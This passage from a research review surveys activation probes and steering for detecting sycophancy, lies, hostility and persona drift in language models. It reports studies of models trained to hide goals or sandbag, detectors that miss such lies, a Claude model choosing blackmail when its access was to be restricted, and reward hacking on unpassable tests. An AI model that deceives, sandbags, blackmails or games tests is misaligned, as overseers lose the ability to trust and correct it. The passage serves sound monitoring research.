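How the direction is found could also matter. Aamir and Bin Adil tested only mean differences, and a trained probe might find a signal that the mean difference misses. One could settle this by taking the conversations from the positive study, reading them at the last prompt token, and comparing both kinds of direction on held-out questions.

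### Sycophancy or plain agreement

A direction that separates agreement from disagreement will detect sycophancy on any test where the user is always wrong. Buchan avoids this problem by testing both sides of each topic. Buchan tells Llama-3-8B that it is a friend in casual conversation, gives it the user's view and asks whether it agrees. On seven of 25 topics, such as cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, the model agreed with the user an average of 93% of the time, whichever side the user took. On settled facts, nearly all the statements it agreed with were true.

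Buchan computed a direction from the difference between the model's mean activations before agreement and before disagreement, then used it to steer the model toward disagreement. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%, but agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 14%. The direction therefore carries a general signal of agreement, as expected from how he built it. Steering may have reduced sycophantic agreement much more because the model has little basis for favouring either side on those topics.

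He also compared the activations that preceded sycophantic and factual agreement. The main ways activations varied within each group overlapped less between the two groups than between random splits of the same data, with a similarity of 0.15 against 0.32. The agreement direction overlapped about equally with both groups, so it didn't distinguish sycophantic from factual agreement. But the two groups also cover different topics, such as pets and planets, which random splits mix. The lower overlap may therefore reflect the change of topic as much as a difference between deference and sincere agreement.

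Vennemeyer and colleagues found a clearer separation between genuine and sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B. In early layers, the directions for the two behaviours were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine fell to 0.07, and mean-difference directions separated the behaviours with an AUROC above 0.97. Steering toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 17 percentage points across layers and changed the other behaviours by about 1 point. Buchan took his reading at layer 8 of 32, which may be too early for this distinction, though he saw the same general effect on agreement at layer 16.

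However, this separation comes from constructed examples, and Qwen almost never agreed with the false claims on its own. The repeated claim is also true in one kind of agreement ("18 − 12 = 6") and false in the other ("18 − 12 = 5"), so a direction for false statements could separate them without detecting any deference to the user. The researchers steered successfully on more natural conversations, including one set where the unsteered model agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time, but steering doesn't show what the projection tracks there.

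The capitulation probes give some evidence that sycophancy and falsehood are different. Genadi and colleagues compared their directions in Gemma's attention heads with an existing set of truthfulness directions and found an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Steering toward truthfulness improved the accuracy of both answers but hardly changed how often the model capitulated.

### Different social pressures

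The kind of pressure affects behaviour even without role instructions. In the trivia experiments, bare doubt made Qwen flip on 50% of its correct answers, and an emotional appeal on 38%. Llama flipped more often after the emotional appeal (52%) than after bare doubt (38%). A claim of expertise was no more effective than bare doubt in either model. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) similarly found that, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, a stated opinion triggers sycophancy regardless of the expertise the user claims.

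Jain and colleagues looked for a matching difference in the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They put the model in 948 situations with eight kinds of pressure and used role instructions to make it agree out of warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict. For each situation, they subtracted the activation under a neutral role from the activation under the sycophantic one. The three motives shared a main direction but differed along weaker ones. Flattery moved activations most along the directions for seeking approval, while pressure to agree with a group moved them mainly along the directions for harmony and conflict avoidance.

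Adding the eight main directions for seeking approval to the neutral model's activations recovered 98% of the approval-seeking role's effect on behaviour. The results for the other two motives varied too much between situations to be reliable. Removing any motive's directions had under 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output. So these directions can help to produce sycophancy, but the model doesn't depend on them.

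Linear probes separated the motives perfectly from layer 14 onward, but each motive has a fixed role description, and the probes may only detect that description. A more relevant test removed the role instructions, so that only the situation supplied the pressure. Probes still identified the intended motive with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. Probes trained on one kind of prompt and tested on the other reached 81.7% at layer 22, after a correction for the average effect of the role descriptions. But the labels record the pressure each scenario was meant to apply, which may not have changed the model's behaviour. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may reflect regularities in the text of the situations.

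### Whether one reading can cover them all

Baez and colleagues provide the best test of whether one probe can detect sycophancy about both facts and opinions, because their labels come from uninstructed replies and they tested each probe on the other behaviour. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on facts scored 0.91 on opinions, and one trained on opinions scored 0.87 on facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.61 and 0.70. The mean-difference directions for the two behaviours had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In steering, the direction for one behaviour worked on the other almost as well as its own in Gemma, but half as well or less in Llama.

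A probe trained on both behaviours scored at least 0.92 on each, even in Llama. This is possible even when the behaviours' separate directions are perpendicular. Suppose giving way on a fact moves the average activation by (4, 0), and giving way on an opinion moves it by (0, 4). Both movements raise the projection onto the combined direction (0.71, 0.71) by about 2.8, so that projection could detect either behaviour but couldn't tell them apart.

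Factual disputes and disputes about opinions need separate scores because a model can be prone to giving way in one kind of dispute and not the other. Gemma gave way on 74% of factual disputes and 26% of disputes about opinions, while Llama gave way on 34% and 44%. With a single sycophancy score, either model could rank higher, depending on the mix of conversations.

Praise needs a separate reading from agreement. In Qwen3-30B, the praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that steering along it barely affected agreement. A low praise reading is therefore weak evidence that a model will stick to a correct answer. The researchers derived the praise direction from compliments they had inserted, so it still needs testing on praise that a model produces unprompted.

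## Readings during unprompted dishonesty

A judge can recognise capitulation by comparing two answers, but a false answer alone doesn't show whether a model lied or made a mistake. To test a dishonesty reading, researchers therefore need to know what the model believes, and studies establish this in different ways.

### Truth, belief and intent

A "dishonesty" direction might track whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, or whether the model intends to mislead. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are true) from honesty (whether it says what it believes). Larger models were more accurate on this benchmark but no more honest.

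The Anthropic study *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. Under this definition, a model that obeys a request for a wrong answer has lied, even if it isn't trying to mislead anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome.

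Suppose a model has learned, wrongly, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When it sincerely answers "Sydney", a reading of truth should be low, a reading of belief should be high, and a reading of intent to mislead should be low. Other cases give other combinations:

| Case | True? | Believed? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it is Sydney and answers "Sydney" | No | Yes | No |
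| Knows it is Canberra but answers "Sydney" because the user asked for a wrong answer | No | No | No |
| Knows it is Canberra but answers "Sydney" so that the user fails a quiz | No | No | Yes |
| Believes it is Sydney but answers "Canberra" so that the user fails a quiz | Yes | No | Yes |

A "truth" direction can at best track what the model believes, because activations can't contain a fact that the model never learned. A probe trained on facts that the model knows could be tracking either truth or belief, since the two agree on those facts. Telling them apart requires questions that the model gets wrong.

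Measures of belief can also disagree. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers, which raised its reading along a dishonesty direction. The model then gave wrong answers to open questions but still assigned higher probability to the right answers in multiple-choice questions. The more wrong the training answers were, the less a truthfulness probe could separate answers of that kind from the truth.

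### A probe trained on instructed lies

Several later studies reuse a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes and replicates it. Each training example combines a system prompt that encourages honesty or deception with a factual statement missing its last five words, so the probe mostly learns from activations before the text shows whether the statement is true. At test time, a response's score is the average of the probe's scores for all its tokens.

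In the main transfer test, Llama 3.3 70B read role-play transcripts it had not written, in which the assistant plays a character and lies. According to Wang and colleagues, the original study reported an AUROC of 0.964. The probe flagged at least 96% of the deceptive responses at a threshold intended to flag 1% of ordinary ones.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all responses, although the probe classifies each response by its average score. When they used the response averages instead, detection fell to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must therefore be higher, so the original one flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which depends only on how the responses rank.

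Even without this error, the test would provide little evidence about unprompted dishonesty, because the lies in both the training and the test data are prompted. The result also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku and tested it on the role-play transcripts. The configuration closest to the original had an AUROC of 0.696, and the best variant reached 0.816.

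Cooney and colleagues applied the method to 31 open models that they had prompted to lie about trivia. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest responses classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The median across models was 0.84, with a range of 0.64 to 0.95. Accuracy tended to be higher for more capable models.

### Lies without an instruction

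Wang and colleagues tested lie detection in five settings. In two of them, they used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic deployed it, and in the other three they used models with special training:

| Setting | What leads to the false answer | Evidence that the model knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | A role gives the model a motive to lie | It answers truthfully without the pressure |
| Harm Pressure | The user implies a harmful purpose | It answers correctly when the purpose is neutral |
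| Password Lock | Training to imitate a weaker model unless a password appears | It answers correctly with the password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Training to follow an encrypted instruction and deny it | It follows new encrypted instructions |
| Hidden objective | Training to pursue a goal and conceal it | It reveals signs of the goal under some other prompts |

Only Harm Pressure tests dishonesty that doesn't come from a role, an instruction or special training. Even there, the researchers started each answer with an open parenthesis because the model often refused otherwise. They had dropped truth probes after poor results on MASK and the hidden objective, so they don't report how the instructed-lie probe performs on Harm Pressure.

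One direction did detect these lies perfectly in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many candidate directions without using labels, and it marked correct multiple-choice answers. This suggests that the model represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. But the direction tracks the model's belief about an answer, and would probably be of little use outside multiple-choice questions.

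The simplest alternative to a probe is to show the model its own statements and ask whether they are false. This gave an average AUROC of 0.82 across the five settings. The best method, fine-tuning the model to be honest before asking it the same question, reached 0.88.

Cooney and colleagues tested probes on 13 models that they had trained to lie. One group secretly assumes that the user is a woman. Asked to translate a sentence into French, such a model uses feminine endings for the speaker, but if the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says no. Other models invent citations or deliberately do badly at maths. Each detector did much worse on these models than on prompted lies in the models they were built from:

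| Detector | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed-lie probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The instructed-lie probe still tends to score lies higher than honest answers (AUROC 0.75), which shows some transfer. Its balanced accuracy is near chance because its threshold was set on ordinary responses and doesn't suit these. For example, a threshold that flagged 5% of the lies and 1% of the honest answers would give a balanced accuracy of 0.52.

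The drop seems to depend on the content of the lie as well as on whether the lie was prompted or trained. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to conceal the user's gender, the instructed-lie probe still scored only 0.68, so it seems to be poor at detecting this kind of lie in either case. The "did you lie?" probe scored between 0.90 and 0.93 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably explains its drop.

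Kretschmar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Liars' Bench* (2025), a benchmark that covers prompted and trained lies. Cooney and colleagues report that the instructed-lie probe and the unrelated-questions classifier both had balanced accuracy near chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

### Training on more kinds of falsehood

A newer study, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), got much better results with probes trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of examples. In most of them, the assistant makes a true or false statement and then answers a question about whether it was accurate. The falsehoods generally contradict information earlier in the conversation, so the same labels work for any competent model.

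At test time, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No". Subtracting one score from the other removes any bias that the conversation introduces. They tried four kinds of probe. The simplest averages linear probes from several layers, and the most complex is a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers together.

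The test closest to unprompted dishonesty used 90 politically sensitive questions, on which models from Chinese developers often make false statements. The researchers neither told the models to lie nor gave them special training. In every model except the smallest, all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. The linear probes did about as well as the complex ones.

This is strong evidence of transfer, but it has two limits. The researchers kept only answers that a judge rated as clearly false or clearly truthful, so borderline answers don't count against the probes. The false and truthful answers also use different words, so a probe might be responding partly to official phrasing.

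In the hidden-goal tests, the wording gives few clues to whether a denial is false, because two models deny having a goal that only one of them has. With their reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and the transformer probe separated the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that concealed the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately did badly at maths.

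Seven of these models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had performed poorly. Hollinsworth and colleagues changed the training data, the type of probe and the scoring method together, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered most. The transformer probe also didn't clearly beat asking the model. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.908, against 0.913 for comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the follow-up question. The probes also detected agents pursuing hidden side tasks, but the researchers had instructed the agents to pursue them.

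### Which lies detectors miss

Training a lie detector on more kinds of lies doesn't always help it detect new kinds. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to label lies. These detectors answer in text and aren't probes, but they also need to work on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. Their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds they had trained on, but levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75 on others. Combining more datasets didn't close the gap.

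Detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose or denies an ability it has. But detectors trained on one kind of denied ability transferred to deliberately bad chess moves, and those trained on one kind of sycophancy transferred to other kinds. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicts transfer better than their own categories of lies do.

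Results are also weaker for sandbagging in other tests. The model that did badly at maths had the lowest score in the hidden-goal tests. Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.64 on Password Lock when Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the answers, compared with 0.95 on MASK.

False explanations were also hard to detect. Hopkins and colleagues used examples to teach models that a star marks the right option, then put the star next to a wrong one. The models chose it and justified the choice without mentioning the star. Even detectors trained on such cases missed some of them. The models may not have had access to the reason for their choice, in which case their explanations were mistaken but not lies.

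### Deciding what counts as a lie

The same doubt applies to many other test cases. Smith and colleagues argue that a false answer may be a conditioned reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Role-play is also unclear, since the model may just be following an instruction to write fiction. Prompts can also change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be honest in both.

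Cooney and colleagues make the same point about fine-tuning, arguing that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They reviewed seven families of open models that researchers had trained to deceive or conceal, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model trained to assume that the user is female assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

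When the researchers collected responses from their own models, they discarded any whose written reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected new tasks. Their gender models used the intended gender in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other, and the maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. These checks provide better evidence of lying than a denial alone, but they bias the test set towards lies that at least one method can detect, because researchers must detect the hidden belief to prove that a model is lying. This is partly why a judge that read the models' reasoning had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.82.

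Labels can be wrong even for ordinary multiple-choice questions. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the Harm Pressure examples in *Liars' Bench*, and it disputed the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies. If all of those answers were in fact honest, a perfect detector would reach a balanced accuracy of at most 0.83 on these labels. The checking model may also have made mistakes, so the actual limit is uncertain. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a judge reviewed them.

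When a probe misses a supposed lie, either the probe or the label may be wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths model may not have believed it had a hidden goal when they asked about it. Once they put an example of its deliberate mistakes in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They also trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. The probe detected the model's denials to those customers almost perfectly. Under a free-tier prompt, where the model behaved normally, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The model may believe different things about itself in each role. That explanation is plausible, but researchers can't use a probe's low reading to show that there was no lie and then count the case as a success for the probe. They need separate evidence of what the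 model believes, and the added maths example begins to provide it.

Wang, Cooney, Hollinsworth and their colleagues all define a lie by belief alone, so their scores do not show that a probe detects an intention to mislead. Labelling intent would need a different experiment. Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the model believes about its situation and checking whether its behaviour changes. For example, a prompt could tell the model that the listener already knows the truth. A model that lies strategically should then have less reason to continue, while one that lies by reflex would probably give the same false answer.

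## Readings during unprompted hostility and long conversations

AI assistants rarely turn hostile without being asked to, so researchers have few natural examples for testing hostility readings. Two large studies approach the problem indirectly. One measures how far a model moves from its usual assistant character during long conversations, and the other reads emotions such as anger and desperation in transcripts of a model at work.

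### An axis for the assistant character

*The Assistant Axis* studies Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Besides its trait directions, it computes a vector for each of up to 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, each model answers 240 questions under five system prompts, and a judge checks how fully it plays the role. Each model also answers the questions as itself, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

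The axis is the difference between the default assistant and the average role:

$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar h_r$$

Here $R$ is the set of roles that the model fully played, and each $\bar h$ is a mean activation over response tokens. A high projection means the model's activations resemble the default assistant's. The axis is also close to the direction along which the role vectors vary most, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models.

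In Qwen, the traits at the assistant end of the direction include "transparent" and "grounded", and those at the other end include "subversive", "enigmatic" and "dramatic". The direction is therefore not specific to hostility, and a low projection could accompany a poem as well as a threat.

### Which conversations moved the projection

In the long conversations, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. The conversations covered four domains: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Each domain had five user characters with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The model under study had no system prompt.

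In coding and writing conversations, the projection stayed within the assistant's usual range. It fell much further in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, in all three models and with all three simulated users. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept it high, while it was low after users disclosed emotional distress, asked for a particular authorial voice, or pressed the model to describe its inner experience. Some of these requests invite the model to leave its usual character, even though no system prompt tells it to.

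The researchers then converted 15,000 user messages into vectors that capture their meaning and used them to predict the projection of the next reply. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection, but only 10% of the variance in how much the projection had changed since the previous reply. They conclude that the projection depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous value.

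These figures don't establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. Some of the 53% to 77% probably comes from differences between domains, since a message about code is easy to distinguish from one about grief. The change in projection also depends on the previous message, which can be only partly inferred from the latest one. And a message such as "You're still hedging" carries information about the earlier conversation. A cleaner test would add the same final message to different conversations. If only the latest message matters, the projection should be the same after ten turns about grief as after ten turns about debugging.

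### Low projections and harmful replies

*The Assistant Axis* uses "persona drift" for both a fall in the projection and a slide into harmful or bizarre behaviour, which need to be measured separately. It reports projections for the long conversations, so its finding that emotional conversations cause drift is evidence that activations moved, not that the replies were harmful. A good reply to a grieving user may well resemble the default assistant less than a good reply about spreadsheets does.

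The study measured harm separately in a two-turn experiment. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten harmless questions. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful requests, such as asking how to carry out a ransomware attack. A judge model labelled the second reply, and the researchers compared the rate of harmful replies with the first reply's projection.

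Lower projections went with higher harm rates, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 in size, so the projection accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variance. Because the reading comes a turn before the harm, it can't simply reflect harmful words the model has already written. But the role prompts put the model in character, so this isn't a test of unprompted behaviour. The correlation also compares different roles, so it has the same weakness as a correlation pooled across prompts.

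The roles also show why the correlation is only moderate. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harm, so a high projection is somewhat reassuring, but a low one gives little information about which character has replaced the assistant.

Individual conversations give more natural examples. In one, Qwen's projection fell as a user became convinced that the model was conscious, and Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama's projection fell before it endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the conversations and kept the projection from falling below a typical value, the replies were safer. These selected cases don't show how often a low projection accompanies a harmless reply. Measuring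 that would require a judge to score every reply in the 100 conversations on each topic.

*ContextEcho* (2026) instead measures drift in behaviour during long coding sessions, using a judge's scores and automatic checks, such as whether the model still follows a simple output format. Responses the judge marked as drifted also differed in structure, which the study measured separately. *ContextEcho* found drift in coding, where the assistant projection had barely moved. The projection was measured on different sessions and models, so the results don't contradict each other, but behaviour can drift even when the projection is steady.

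### Emotion vectors from stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions that represent emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, including "angry", "hostile" and "desperate", they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. They banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, thoughts and circumstances.

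The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all emotions.

The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionless dialogues and found the directions along which these varied most. They took enough of these directions to cover half the variance, and removed each emotion vector's component along them:

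$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v \cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

Here $u_1$ to $u_k$ are the directions from the neutral dialogues, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. For example, if neutral text varied mainly along the first coordinate, the vector (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The main findings were the same without this step.

This correction removes variation that appears in neutral text, but not variation from the circumstances that accompany an emotion in the stories. Desperate characters tend to face deadlines, debts and shrinking options, so the "desperate" vector could represent those situations as well as the feeling. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), which rebuilt the 171 vectors in a Gemma model, adds that they represent emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction rather than as it appears in natural text.

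Unlike persona vectors, the story vectors don't depend on telling a model to act out a trait, but they represent the anger of whoever the text is about.

### Anger and desperation without steering

Sofroniew and colleagues measured each vector's reading in transcripts from over 6,000 evaluation scenarios. For each vector, they ranked the transcripts by the average reading on the assistant's tokens and examined the top fifty. These examples show what transcripts with high readings can look like, but not how many hostile replies have low readings.

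One of the anger cases is a request to make a game more engaging for young, low-income players who spend heavily on its chance-based features. The anger reading was high while the model reasoned about how the features would exploit these players, lower when it refused, and much lower when it offered other help. In transcripts from the model's training, the "angry" vector also activated on refusals, including a refusal to design features that would addict children. The model wasn't attacking the user in these cases, so an alarm based on the anger reading would flag some of its better behaviour.

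There is less evidence for hostility itself. The study uses its "hostile" vector in an experiment on which activities the model prefers, and its scores for harsh replies come from steering. Neither shows whether the vector's reading rises when an unsteered model is hostile to a user.

Desperation is more closely linked to misconduct. In one test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned that an executive, Kyle, was about to restrict its access and was having an affair. The study used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. In one transcript, the "desperate" reading first rose sharply at an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep his secret. It was high again when the model wrote that it had seven minutes left and chose blackmail, then fell when the model returned to routine email.

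The researchers also wrote six versions of the scenario and sampled 50 replies to each. Versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings, even before the reply began. But the readings before the reply are identical for all 50 samples of a version, so this comparison has only six data points. With six points, a correlation at least as strong as 0.8 would arise by chance slightly more than 5% of the time. The result suggests that more desperate versions of the scenario produce more blackmail, but it does not show that the reading can identify which replies to the same version will contain it.

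In the reward-hacking case, the model is given a coding task in which it must sum a list faster than Python allows, so it can't complete the task honestly. The "desperate" reading was low during the first attempt, rose as tests failed, and rose further as the model considered a shortcut that worked only for the test lists. It dropped once the tests passed. This is a single transcript, and the reading can also rise without cheating. In another session, it rose when the model noticed it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient.

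Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that such readings may track the model's situation rather than an emotion. On this view, the "desperate" reading rises because the model is running out of options and falls when it finds a way forward, whether honest or not. Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model trying to prove an unprovable statement. The "desperate" reading fell when the model settled on a trivial approach, and the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

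The incorrect proof doesn't decide between the two views, since a person who believed a faulty proof would be pleased with it too. In the same report's unsteered transcripts of destructive actions, positive emotions accompanied more destruction and negative emotions accompanied less. Desperation, however, came before reward hacking, so a monitor can't treat negative emotion in general as a warning sign. Peiris suggests reading the emotion vectors in episodes where the model hid what it had done. If they stayed flat while features for concealment were active, an emotion monitor would miss those episodes.

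### Whose emotion the reading follows

A reading taken on the user's message mostly reflects the user. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply, such as a complaint about a useless answer. Readings at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Readings at the colon also predicted readings during the reply better (0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

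The 0.87 correlation is between two projections, so it doesn't show that either matches the emotion a reader would see in the reply. It may also partly reflect differences between emotions. For example, the "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases, and a vector that is always high in both places raises a correlation pooled across emotions.

The researchers also looked for separate vectors for the user's and the assistant's emotions. They instead found one set for whoever is speaking and a nearly perpendicular set for the other party, so the same "angry" vector can represent an angry user during the user's turn and an angry assistant during the assistant's. Replacing the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave very similar vectors.

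Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, explains that while Claude writes a story, the emotion vectors temporarily follow the character's emotions and may then return to Claude's own. A high anger reading on the assistant's tokens may therefore come from a villain's speech that the user requested. In the training transcripts, most high readings came from emotional text that the task called for or from material in the prompt.

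Sofroniew and colleagues call the vectors "local" because they follow the emotion relevant to the current and upcoming text. Earlier context can also affect them. In one test, a user said that their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. The late-layer readings for the two versions differed during the party description, and differed widely at the colon before the reply.

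To look for a lasting emotional state, the researchers trained another probe on dialogues in which characters felt one of 15 emotions but sometimes hid it or talked about something else. The probe identified the emotion in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. On natural documents its readings were weak, and the passages that scored highest had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state may still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or the model may recover the emotion from earlier tokens when it is relevant.

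### Hostile disposition or hostile content

A hostile disposition is a tendency to treat people with hostility across many situations, including ones that don't call for it. Hostile content can appear without that tendency. Reading only the assistant's tokens, or only the last token before the reply, removes some of the confusion. If the anger vector works as Sofroniew and colleagues describe, we would expect roughly these readings:

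| Conversation | User's tokens | Before the reply | Assistant's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A furious user gets a calm answer | High | Low | Low |
| The model writes a villain's speech on request | Low | High | High |
| The model angrily refuses a harmful request | Low | High | High |
| The model insults a polite user | Low | High | High |

Reading only the assistant's tokens excludes the furious user's text. Reading before the reply also prevents the model's own hostile words from producing the result. Neither restriction distinguishes the insult case from the villain or refusal cases, because the model may already be preparing angry text at the colon before the reply.

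That requires matched conversations, which have the same topic, request and user tone and differ only in whether the model is hostile. Suppose the anger reading averages 6 for hostile replies and 5 for polite ones when the user is angry, and 2 for hostile replies and 1 for polite ones when the user is calm. If 80% of hostile replies but only 20% of polite replies go to angry users, the overall averages are 5.2 for hostile replies and 1.8 for polite ones. The overall gap is 3.4, even though hostile and polite replies differ by only 1 when the user's tone is the same.

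Researchers can also vary the target of the hostility while keeping the wording almost the same. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested an earlier claim that a "pain" direction responds to harm aimed at the model and not to a user's suffering. The claim held in some early and middle layers, most clearly in Qwen2.5-32B, but failed in late layers. Although the test concerned pain rather than hostility, it shows that comparing targets can give opposite results at different layers, so researchers should choose the layer before they see the results.

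A reading taken at the colon, before the reply begins, is the same every time the model answers a given prompt, even if it answers politely nine times and rudely once. The reading can at best predict the chance of a rude answer. Testing this requires many different prompts and several replies to each, with a judge who scores hostility without seeing the readings.

A disposition also doesn't have to be active all the time. A model that turns hostile whenever users criticise it may have an ordinary anger reading while it discusses recipes. Anthropic suggests watching for spikes in readings such as desperation as an early warning, which could detect this hostility when it occurs. To measure the disposition, researchers would need to provoke the model in many matched ways and record how often it turns hostile. They could then ask it an unrelated question, as in the two-turn experiment on the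 assistant axis but without the roles, and check whether the anger reading after the provocation predicts hostility in the next reply.

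## Activation shifts after fine-tuning

### Measuring a shift

The fine-tuning claim concerns the change in a model's mean activation on the same prompts before and after training. In symbols:

$$\Delta = \bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}}, \qquad s = \Delta\cdot\hat v, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{s}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Here $\hat v$ is the trait direction scaled to length 1, $\Delta$ is the whole shift, $s$ is the part of the shift along the trait direction, and $\cos\theta$ measures how closely $\Delta$ lines up with $\hat v$.

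Suppose fine-tuning moves the mean activation from (1, 2) to (5, 1), and the trait direction is (0.6, 0.8). The shift is (4, −1), so the projection onto the trait direction rises by 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6. The whole shift has length 4.12, so its cosine with the trait direction is 1.6 / 4.12 = 0.39. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the squared length that lies along the trait direction, about 15%. The other 85% is perpendicular to that direction and may have nothing to do with the trait.

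The two models can get the same prompts and still process different text, because each one writes its own answers. If researchers average over those answers, the shift has two parts:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\bar h_{\text{after}}(T_{\text{after}}) - \bar h_{\text{before}}(T_{\text{after}})}_{\text{same text, new weights}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar h_{\text{before}}(T_{\text{after}}) - \bar h_{\text{before}}(T_{\text{before}})}_{\text{old weights, new text}}$$

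The original model wrote the answers $T_{\text{before}}$, and the fine-tuned model wrote $T_{\text{after}}$. For example, suppose the original model has a reading of 1.0 on its own answers and 2.2 on the fine-tuned model's answers, and the fine-tuned model has a reading of 2.6 on its own. The total rise is 1.6, of which 1.2 comes from the change in text and 0.4 from the change in weights.

Fine-tuning can drastically change the text a model writes. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 on programming examples, and it then answered most open-ended questions with code. Activations averaged over such answers would shift a lot even if the model's character had not changed. Measuring activations at the last token of the prompt avoids this problem too.

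### When fine-tuning amounts to steering

Beckmann and Butlin's account, in which an adapter adds one constant vector to the residual stream, is easiest to see with the smallest kind of adapter. A rank-one adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ in place and learns two vectors, $a$ and $b$:

$$W'x = Wx + (a\cdot x)\,b$$

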